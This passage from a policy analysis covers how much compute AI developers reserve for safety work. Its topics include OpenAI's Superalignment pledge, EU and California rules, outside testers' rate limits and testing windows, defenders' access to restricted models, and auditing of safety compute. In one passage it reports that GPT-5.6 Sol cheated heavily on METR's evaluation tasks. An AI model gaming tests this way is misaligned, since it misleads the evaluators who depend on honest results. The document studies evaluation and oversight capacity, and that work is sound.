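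According to these sources, the team's chips came out of the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

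Five sources said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources said that with Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. If they are right, the public pledge did little to protect the team's compute once the team had lost its advocate.

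Some of the evidence comes from named people. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. None of this shows that OpenAI treated the team worse than others, because every research group has some requests refused when chips are scarce, and Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI granted other teams' requests.

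According to a summary by Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That supports Fortune's account, although the two reports may share some sources.

### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published a letter in which five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. The senators described the pledge as 20 percent of the company's "computing resources" and left out the words "to date".

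Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. According to NDTV, Altman then posted that at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" would go to safety work throughout OpenAI. Kwon had referred to resources that the company "had secured", but Altman omitted that limit, which made the promise sound much larger.

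OpenAI is right that it never reserved the compute for one team. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it described separately from its safety work on current models. If it now counts all safety work towards the 20 percent, it is counting work it originally presented as additional.

Suppose the example developer, whose figures are all illustrative, promises 5 percent of its compute for alignment research, then decides that the promise covers all safety work. It gives 2,000 GPUs to monitors, 2,000 to the shared reserve for evaluations and incidents, and 1,000 to research. The company can still report 5 percent even though research gets only 1 percent of its compute.

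There is fairly strong evidence that the Superalignment team received far less than 20 percent. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI as a whole is keeping the pledge, because neither Kwon nor Altman said how many GPU-hours the company had counted. The four-year period also runs until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading, OpenAI could still deliver all the promised compute in the last few months.

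### How much compute 20 percent is

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge, and that amount doubles every year. It then has 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. Running all its units throughout the four years gives 1,500 unit-years, where one unit-year is one unit running for a year.

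| What "20 percent" could mean (illustrative) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total, unit-years | Share of four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the current stock, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| The same total, all in the last year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| The same total, all in the last year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 5.3% |
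| A fifth of one year's use of the original stock, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same total, all in the last year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1.3% |

Safety work gets 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Most people who hear "20 percent" probably think of the reading in the first row, but OpenAI's words fit the last four rows, in which safety work gets between 1.3 and 5.3 percent of the compute the company uses over the period.

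The faster a company's compute grows, the smaller the share it has promised. By the estimates cited earlier, OpenAI's stock of chips more than quadrupled in 2025. If a company's stock quadrupled every year, a fifth of the original stock would come to 0.9 percent of its compute over four years.

The 1 to 2 percent that the New Yorker reported is too little for any evenly spread version of the pledge, since even the smallest requires 5 percent in the first year. It is consistent with the versions that leave all the compute until the last year. Waiting would have made some sense, because OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher first and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. But the team also needed chips for its early experiments, and one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. A team also can't plan its next quarter around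 a pledge that allows the company to provide nothing for three years.

The word "secured" is also unclear. It could mean only chips that were already running, or also chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. If the company in the table had another 150 units on order when it made its pledge, a fifth would be 50 units instead of 20.

The age of the hardware also affects how much computing power a percentage pledge provides. If 2 percent of a company's chips go to safety research, and these run at a third of the speed of the others, the researchers have only about 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. Old chips may also have too little memory to run the newest models, which are the ones a team studying the control of powerful AI most needs to test.

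### A third of the research budget

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A share of the current budget grows with the company, so it avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge. However, the target covers spending rather than compute, so a company could meet it without giving its safety teams any more chips.

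The example developer spends 3.3 million dollars a day on compute for capability research and safety work together. If that were its whole research budget, a third would be 1.1 million dollars a day, compared with the 300,000 it now spends on safety. The extra 800,000 dollars would pay for about 13,300 more GPUs at 2.50 dollars an hour each. The company could also spend all of it on salaries. At a million dollars per researcher per year, it could hire 292 people, who would have to share the same 5,000 GPUs with the existing staff.

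Some projects may need more staff, so a rule about money isn't necessarily worse than one about chips, but it doesn't solve a shortage of chips. A company that adopts the one-third target should therefore state separately how much of the money will go to compute.

Publishing the share of compute used for safety also doesn't commit a developer to maintaining it. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety describes past use, so a lower figure next year would not by itself break a promise.

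### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Its guidelines call for developers to do this work continuously throughout a model's life, but the Act doesn't specify how many chips they must use for it.

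The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to giving the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate resources, including compute. They also commit to giving evaluation teams enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and reruns.

But the code doesn't set a number of GPUs or a percentage, so a company can call almost any budget "adequate" until somebody shows that it wasn't. The best evidence of an inadequate budget would be the signs of shortage described earlier, such as many attempts that hit the token limit.

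Rules about when to test may be easier to enforce. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might write a policy to satisfy the code and SB 53, California's AI transparency law. The developer would run light tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, and after each phase of post-training. It would also test before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it. It would carry out a full risk assessment before release and repeat it at least every six months for its best model on the market, with exceptions for models that haven't changed or that it is about to replace.

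METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with either set of rules and is not a recommendation. The draft's schedule can still be used to estimate how much compute such a duty would take. If the example developer begins testing when a model has had one thirty-second of its final training compute, that compute doubles five times before training ends. At 2,083 GPU-hours for each round of light tests, five rounds take about 10,400 GPU-hours. The full evaluation before release takes another 69,400. The total is about 80,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000, which is less than 0.2 percent of the company's yearly safety compute.

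Such a small amount would barely count toward a percentage rule, but the test date matters a great deal. Under METR's draft, a developer goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. A lack of chips for testing would therefore delay the company's own product, so managers have a strong reason to provide them. They also have a reason to accept shorter tests, so the developer still needs a rule requiring adequate compute.

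California's law works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't require any amount of compute for safety work, but the state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a developer wrote "2,000 GPUs within 30 minutes" into its framework, the state could enforce what had been a voluntary promise. This gives developers a good reason to use vaguer wording, such as "appropriate resources".

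### A drafting checklist

The table compares OpenAI's 2023 pledge with terms the example developer could adopt. The developer's figures are illustrative, and a company with different workloads would need different ones.

| Term | OpenAI's pledge | The example developer's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | Average computing power in use during the quarter, in H100-equivalents, including rented chips |
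| Period | Four years, with no schedule | Every quarter |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment; in the 2024 reply, safety work across the company | 5 percent for all safety work, with at least 1 percent for safety research |
| Models and chips | Not specified | Access to the newest models, and the same mix of chips as capability research |
| Time to delivery | Not specified | 2,000 GPUs for incidents within 30 minutes of a request |
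| Who may override it | Not specified | The chief executive or a named deputy, in writing, for up to 24 hours |
| If the company misses it | Not specified | A public notice within 30 days, with the amount requested, the amount delivered, the delay and the reason |

The base should be an average over the quarter, because otherwise a large delivery of chips in the last week would make the company miss its target. The company also has to disclose the base, at least to an auditor, because without it nobody can work out how many chips the safety team can expect from a 5 percent pledge.

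A pledge or legal duty should list the kinds of work that qualify and set a separate minimum for each, or monitoring will gradually use up the chips meant for research. The list should exclude vague categories. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. Almost any project that makes a model more reliable could qualify as "safety-adjacent".

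Somebody must be able to override a compute pledge, for example to keep a hospital's service running during an outage, but that person shouldn't need the same chips to meet their own targets. According to Kahn's sources, the executives who ran research and technology at OpenAI helped decide whether the safety team got extra compute. They may have decided in good faith, but they also had to supply other projects from the same stock.

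A reorganisation can also leave nobody to claim the promised compute. The pledge to the Superalignment team covered four years, but the team lasted less than one. The example developer should name the person who may request the chips, and a successor who takes over that right if the company closes or merges the team. Without a successor, the company could free up the compute by disbanding the team.

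The remedy for a missed promise should depend on what the compute was for. If safety research gets 0.8 percent of compute one quarter instead of the promised 1 percent, the company can add the missing GPU-hours to the next quarter, perhaps with another 10 percent for the delay. Later GPU-hours don't help an incident team whose chips arrived six hours late. For that failure, the company could pause some of its internal agents until a drill shows that the 2,000 GPUs arrive on time, which would give the teams that run those agents a reason to keep the reserve working.

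### A percentage compared with a service guarantee

A service guarantee, such as 2,000 GPUs within 30 minutes, suits incidents much better than a percentage. The example developer's incident team uses about 0.04 percent of the company's compute over a year. A pledge of 0.04 percent would therefore match the team's average need but be nearly useless in an emergency.

A drill can test the guarantee on any night, but checking a percentage pledge takes a full quarter. Managers about to miss the percentage can also make up the shortfall by running unnecessary safety jobs in the final week.

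On the other hand, a service guarantee doesn't grow with the company. The same 2,000 GPUs may be enough if incidents stay the same size, but if the company runs twice as many agents, there could be twice as many transcripts to search. The company should recalculate the guarantee at least once a year and after every serious incident.

A company could also fully meet a service guarantee while giving its safety researchers too little compute. A percentage pledge suits researchers better, provided that it applies every quarter and to the company's current compute. Monitoring needs compute in proportion to the agents it checks.

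The example developer could commit on one page to 1 percent of compute for safety research each quarter, 0.2 GPUs of monitoring for each GPU running agents, and 2,000 GUPs available within 30 minutes for incidents. It should also promise 965 GPUs for the three days of testing before each release decision, because release evaluations need a set amount of compute at a set time. If the developer has to use those GPUs for a large incident first, it should delay the release.

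## Capacity for outside testers and defenders

The 965 GPUs that the example developer promises before each release are for its own staff. Outside testers usually reach a new model over the internet and can work only as fast as the developer lets them. The same is true of security teams that get a powerful model early to repair their software before criminals have similar tools.

### How outsiders get compute

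Outside testers usually reach an unreleased model through an API that the developer runs. They run the tasks and tools on their own machines, while the model runs on the developer's chips. METR has its own testing platform, Hawk, but still needed OpenAI's API to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final version, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards.

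The developer sets a rate limit on the access point and may also give the tester free credits, which pay for tokens but don't make them arrive faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, through direct payment or help with the cost of using its models. METR refuses payment but accepts free tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

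If a model's weights are public, outside testers can run it on their own or public machines. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen this way, without the companies' involvement. If the weights are secret, the main alternative to using the API is to work inside the company, which Anthropic began letting METR do in October 2026.

### How much time testers get

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often shared one rate-limited access point with other testers and quickly reached its cap. Axios doesn't give figures for the limits or name the testers who complained about time.

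Companies publish some testing periods in the reports that accompany new models. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these periods with help from Anthropic's Claude and spot-checked the results. The testers listed include AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

| Model | Tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
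| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, for two checkpoints |

The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and AISI had three for Opus 4.6. But very short periods aren't new. METR had six days with o1-preview. Many companies don't publish how long testers had, so the list isn't enough to confirm that testers generally have less time than they used to.

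Extra tokens don't always make up for a short testing period. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why testers need spare capacity. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of the length of task it could handle was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. A tester in that position may want to repair the tasks and rerun them, which takes time and tokens. METR doesn't blame these problems on a shortage of either, and its report doesn't include the length of the testing period or the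 rate limit.

### What a shared limit does to a test

Suppose the example developer gives five outside testers one access point with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute (all figures are illustrative). If they share it equally, each gets 400,000 tokens a minute. One tester plans 500 tasks with 10 attempts each and 1 million tokens per attempt, or 5 billion tokens in all. That takes 12,500 minutes, or about 8.7 days.

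In a five-day window, the tester can use only 2.88 billion tokens and has to drop 42 percent of the attempts. If it keeps every task, it can make five or six attempts at each instead of ten. If the model solves a task one time in ten, there is then a better than even chance that it fails every attempt and the task looks impossible for it.

Even this assumes that the tests start immediately. If the tester spends two days connecting the model and repairing tasks, only three days are left to run the tests. The table compares three remedies for that case.

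| Change (illustrative) | Days left for running tests | Attempts finished, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1,728 |
| Earlier access, so that preparation is over when the window opens | 5 | 2,880 |
| A ten-day window | 8 | 4,608 |
| A private limit of 2 million tokens a minute | 3 | 5,000, in 1.7 days |

The private limit helps most, and it takes few chips. At the speed assumed for the release evaluation, one private limit of 2 million tokens a minute needs about 28 GPUs, and five need 139. Reserving those 139 GPUs for five days costs about $42,000 at the developer's own rate, or $285,000 at the price customers might have paid for the output. If the model ran at a quarter of the assumed speed, the cost would quadruple but still be small compared with the company's compute spending over the same five days.

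A private limit can also be too low. If the tester gives the hardest 5 percent of its tasks 50 million tokens per attempt, the total rises to 17.25 billion tokens, which takes six days even at 2 million a minute. Finishing in three days would require 4 million a minute. The developer should therefore ask for each tester's plan and divide the tokens, including reruns, by the minutes available.

A longer window is the better remedy when a single attempt takes days or when, as in Apollo's case, people first have to design the experiments. Earlier access helps testers prepare, but results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the final version.

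Early versions also need testing in their own right. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the breach did involve a model that OpenAI ran only internally. Giving testers a faster access point in the week before release is too late to address such risks.

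*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) supports giving testers enough capacity, calling it a measurement failure if an avoidable budget limit keeps a model from showing what it can do. Testers should report the rate limit and who set it alongside the token budget, since readers may otherwise mistake the effects of slow access for a weak model.

The guarantee should also cover theft of a tester's key. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and consumed a substantial amount of credits. If that happened during a five-day test, the thief could use up the tester's rate limit as well as its credits. The developer should be able to replace a stolen key within an hour and extend the testing window by the time lost.

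### When the tested company supplies the compute

A developer that runs the model for a tester can usually read the tester's questions. If those questions later end up in training data, the next model may score well because it has seen the test. OpenAI offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't keep their requests.

Dangerous tests need monitoring while they run. After incidents in cyber evaluations run by outside testers, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. An automatic monitor could stop a dangerous run without storing the tester's questions where the developer's staff could read them. The tester could keep the full record for investigators to use after an accident.

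A developer that can stop an outside test can also slow it. Nobody quoted by Axios accuses a developer of slowing a test to hide a bad result, but an outside tester can't easily distinguish that from a slowdown caused by heavy customer demand. A fixed private limit gives the tester grounds to complain in either case.

Dependence can affect a tester's work even if the developer never changes the limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this. METR is unusually open about the pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it examined internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could withdraw without public notice. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible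 nor very relevant, and it says that its need for good working relationships affected such judgements, though it stands by its conclusions.

Contracts give the developer further control. In the excerpts OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's outputs count as the company's confidential information, and testers need written approval before they publish. METR says it changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

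### What embedded evaluators and public compute would change

Anthropic's arrangement with METR removes some of these controls. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or model architecture details. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may publicly say whether it thinks those redactions were justified. SecureBio, which has a lower level of access, still needs approval to publish.

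Evaluators with employee-level access compete with employees for chips and may not get enough, as reportedly happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. An embedded evaluation team should therefore have its own guaranteed allocation, separate from that of the internal safety teams. Otherwise, each chip it uses will come from colleagues it depends on for information.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators must be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. They can still have other financial ties to it. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have published an open letter against such commercial ties. Nonprofits would use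 their own funding, which makes them more independent but limits how many can take part.

OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

Public money would end testers' dependence on free credits, but they would still depend on the developer for access to its models. After a release, testers can sometimes get access elsewhere. For example, a tester who buys access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud doesn't depend on OpenAI's machines. Before a release, the only way to test without going through the developer would be to put a copy of the weights in a secure data centre run by a government or another trusted body. The 139 GPUs in the example are few enough for a public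 facility. The risk of theft is a harder problem, and it makes developers reluctant to hand over unreleased weights.

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a smaller step, in which developers would sell outside safety groups access to their best internal models without a markup. At the example developer, where customers pay 17.10 dollars for output that costs 2.50 to produce, the same budget would then buy nearly seven times as many tokens. The essay ranks cost and rate limits fourth among five causes of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access. Extra tokens would not fix the three causes it ranks as more serious, which are unreleased models, late releases and safeguards that block legitimate research.

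### Scarce models for defenders

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. It gave selected organisations access to study the danger and strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). About 50 organisations took part, including operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. OpenAI also first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Security teams can apply for special access through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

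Credits for outside testers and defenders are useful only if there are enough chips to run their work. At the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra, a $1 million credit would buy 25 billion output tokens. A defender limited to 400,000 tokens a minute would need 43 days to use them all, and attackers might have found the same flaws by then.

On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to 120. An administration official confirmed the opposition that night, according to The Edge Singapore. The Journal's unnamed sources said officials feared Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's use. The officials also had security concerns, so compute may not have been the deciding reason.

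In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint". Six months later, the company told investors it had consistently been short of compute. Both statements could be true if Anthropic was ready to serve the 70 newcomers ahead of its ordinary customers.

The limit per organisation largely determines whether newcomers would crowd out the government. At the example developer (illustrative figures), 70 organisations with 400,000 tokens a minute each would need about 390 GPUs, less than 1 percent of the chips that serve customers. If each could use 10 million tokens a minute to search large amounts of code, they would need about 9,700 GPUs, more than a fifth of those chips. A developer could admit all of them at the lower limit and raise it for those with an urgent flaw to repair. It could also guarantee the government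 a fixed rate, which would protect the government's work without excluding anyone else.

### A safety reservation or a favoured customer

The entry test for reserved chips also works for defenders. Suppose a hospital software company is using a model to search for flaws in its products, and has to decide which to repair before a model with similar hacking skills goes on general sale in six weeks. The company can name the decision, the deadline and the harm, so its search qualifies. Using the model to write new features would be ordinary customer work, however important the customer. The company's right to reserved chips should end once it has released the repairs.

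Whether defenders pay for access doesn't show whether a programme serves safety, because a defender can pay full price for work that prevents serious harm, and a developer can give away credits to win a large customer. A better sign is whether a volunteer who maintains widely used free software gets the same priority as a bank. If only large customers get in, the programme is probably a way of selling early access, and those customers also gain an advantage over competitors who have to wait.

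The developer should apply the same test to government use and count only defensive work as safety-critical. Searching a public hospital network for flaws qualifies, but the NSA's foreign intelligence gathering and an agency's ordinary office work do not. A government may have good reasons to buy priority for those uses too, but the developer should treat them as commercial contracts.

Defenders' chips should be separate from those of outside testers and the incident team. A serious flaw in widely used software could make hundreds of organisations ask for more capacity on the same day, when the developer may also be investigating its own systems. The customer business can supply the defenders' guaranteed rate, as it does for the misuse filter, and slow free users first if demand jumps.

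## Checking that the capacity was provided and used

A developer that promises chips to its safety teams or to outside testers needs a way to show that it provided them. The most detailed public figures so far come from Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026. According to Mint, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, went to safety work. In the part of that research carried out by AI, the safety share was about 12 percent.

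### What Anthropic's two figures mean

Some press reports misstated what these figures are percentages of. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg, 2026) reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that AI-driven work used 12 percent of research compute. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) describes both figures correctly. Each is the share of a pool of research compute that went to safety, and neither includes the chips that serve customers.

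The percentage reported for safety depends on which total it is measured against. If research took two thirds of Anthropic's compute that week, as it did in the first half of the year, 6 percent of research compute was about 4 percent of the total. The example developer (illustrative figures) could truthfully report its 5,000 safety GPUs as 5 percent of all its chips or as 9 percent of the chips it uses for research and safety together.

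The two figures also mean that AI-driven work can't have used much more than half of the research compute, because 12 percent of a larger share would be more than 6 percent of the total.

One week of data shows that Anthropic can produce such a number and roughly how large the share is, but not whether the share is rising or whether July was typical. Anthropic also chose the week. There is no sign that it picked a flattering one, but the week ended three days before the company began searching its own tests for security incidents, so the 6 percent leaves out one of the most urgent safety jobs of that summer.

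Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method, and Infobae reports that it also acknowledges safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A small share of compute is therefore weak evidence that safety research is being neglected. Press accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing give no figure for safety spending, so there is also little to check the share against.

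Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and says its embedded outside evaluators will monitor key metrics such as these. The evaluators could improve the compute figure with little effort by choosing the sample weeks themselves, at random and only after the weeks are over.

### An accounting scheme with an outside auditor

Dean and Larsen propose a much more thorough system in their November 2026 plan for slowing AI development. It has six steps:

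1. The company logs every workload with its GPU-hours, its owner or access key, and the type of chip, time, model and data. The entry for a monitor also points to the work it checks, and the entry for a research job points to the agent that started it.
2. Staff convert the GPU-hours of different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capability work from everything else.
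4. The company estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work.
5. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, conversion ratios, unresolved discrepancies and estimated error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
6. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

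Their example of a disclosure uses invented figures for a company that has not slowed its research.

| Use of compute in Dean and Larsen's example | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that later feeds into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The pointers from monitors to the work they check would be especially useful for judging a reservation. An auditor could list the agent jobs that no monitor points to, and use GPU-hours to calculate the monitoring overhead of the rest without relying on a company's estimate.

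The random sample would catch widespread mislabelling but could easily miss a small amount. If a tenth of the non-capability compute is mislabelled, 30 independent draws have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 percent is, the chance is 45 percent. The sample would also hardly ever include a small urgent job. At the example developer, a log search of 50 GPU-hours would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of appearing in a fortnightly report.

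Lifland explains that the auditor has to verify both that the compute it can see follows the published split and that the company isn't using other compute it can't see. Logs help with the first check but can't settle the second, because unrecorded compute doesn't appear in them. The auditor would have to compare the logs with other records, such as purchases, rental contracts and electricity bills.

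Chips may eventually provide such records themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues receipts for workloads. A developer could use these receipts to prove that a deployed model ran under automated oversight. It could also combine all the receipts from a set of chips to prove that those chips did not do some other kind of work in a given month.

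### How much error an audit would leave

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company ordered to cut its capability research would have a strong incentive to leave compute out of the accounts or mislabel it, and some of this could happen without the leadership's knowledge. They want companies to publish the figures where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety framework that California's law requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect executives who could be liable for a false report to check their own accounts more carefully.

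Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat. The estimate assumes that companies adopt those measures, and nobody has yet tested it on a working system. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

An error of 6 percent would probably be acceptable for checking whether a company has cut its research to 20 percent. If it means 6 percent of all compute, a reported capability share of 64 percent could really be 70, which is still far from 20. But other research, which includes safety, is only 4 percent. An error of the same size could be larger than all the compute the company uses for safety research, so an auditor would need to check that figure much more precisely.

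### Why a share can't show that a reservation worked

A chip usage log doesn't record what the chips were available for. Suppose the example developer keeps all its promises (all figures are illustrative). Its monitors use 2,000 GPUs and its safety researchers use 1,000. The other 2,000 are a shared reserve for evaluations and incidents. Together, these need only about 595,000 GPU-hours a year, or an average of 68 GPUs.

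Under Dean and Larsen's categories, the rest of the reserve would count as idle when nobody used it and as capability research when capability researchers borrowed it. The company would publish a safety share of about 3.1 percent, although it had kept 5 percent of its chips available for safety work all year.

Managers can bring that figure to 5 percent by filling the reserve with safety experiments, but that would leave no chips free for an incident. A public target for the share could therefore weaken the reserve it was meant to protect.

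### Measures that can

The direct way to check a reservation is to record whether the promised capacity arrived on time. Most of the measures below need only timestamps and a count of GPUs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can make it look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | Minutes from the request until the promised GPUs are producing useful output | An average that hides one very bad night |
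| Refused requests | GPU-hours that staff asked for and didn't get by the deadline, including requests they reduced or withdrew | Staff who have given up asking |
| Tests cut short | Planned attempts that never ran, plus attempts that hit a limit while still making progress | A plan that testers shrank in advance |
| Late returns | Reserved GPUs that borrowers kept, times the hours past the recall deadline | A reserve that nobody ever recalls |
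| Drill results | GPUs working 30 minutes after an unannounced request | Drills at quiet hours |

The company should publish each figure with the number of requests, tests, recalls or drills behind it. Zero late returns from 50 recalls is good news, but a company that never recalled any chips would also report zero. Testers should file their plan before they know how many chips they will get, since otherwise they may plan only for what is available.

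Refusals are the hardest to count, because a researcher who expects one will often ask a colleague informally or scale down the experiment without telling anyone. The auditor should read the scheduler's records and also ask the safety teams what work they would have done with more chips.

Anthropic already publishes measures of this kind for its monitors. According to Infobae, it tracks their coverage, latency (how quickly they check an action) and escalation rate. Its compute disclosure includes no such measures for evaluations or incident response. Adding them would probably be easier than improving the 6 percent figure, because timing a request doesn't require deciding what counts as safety research.

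Drills alone give little statistical confidence. If the example developer passes all four of its quarterly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it also recalls a few lent GPUs at a random time every week and gets them back on time in all 52 weeks, it can rule out a failure rate above about 6 percent for such recalls. But recalling a few GPUs is an easier test than meeting a request for 2,000, so the company needs both the drills and the weekly recalls.

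### A year on target and a failed week

Suppose the example developer's managers fill the whole reserve with safety experiments, so that safety work uses 5 percent of compute every week. To avoid wasting work, engineers have set the scheduler so that nobody can interrupt an experiment in its first two days.

One night in June, the duty officer learns of a break-in and requests 2,000 GPUs to search 9.2 million transcripts. The officer phones researchers at home and gets 500 within half an hour. The other 1,500 are running experiments that started that evening, and they become available 48 hours after the request. The search takes 42,600 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. The responders finish 24,000 of them in the first two days and the rest in a little over nine more hours.

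| Measure for that week (illustrative) | Promised or expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of all compute | 5% | 5% |
| GPUs available after 30 minutes | 2,000 | 500 |
| Time until all 2,000 were available | 30 minutes | 48 hours |
| GPU-hours returned late | 0 | 71,250 |
| Time to finish the search | 21 hours | 57 hours |

The share of compute used for safety work doesn't fall even in the week of the failure, because the chips the responders couldn't get were doing other safety work. If the last transcripts show a second way into the company's systems, the intruder has had an extra day and a half to use it.

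A poorly chosen performance measure could hide the failure too. If the company had also recalled a few GPUs once every week that year and got them back in 20 minutes each time, its median delivery time for the year would be 20 minutes. The average would be 74 minutes, which would make the reserve look always a bit slow when it had actually failed badly once. The company should therefore publish its slowest delivery time, or list every request that missed the deadline and explain why.

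### Secrecy, cost and privacy

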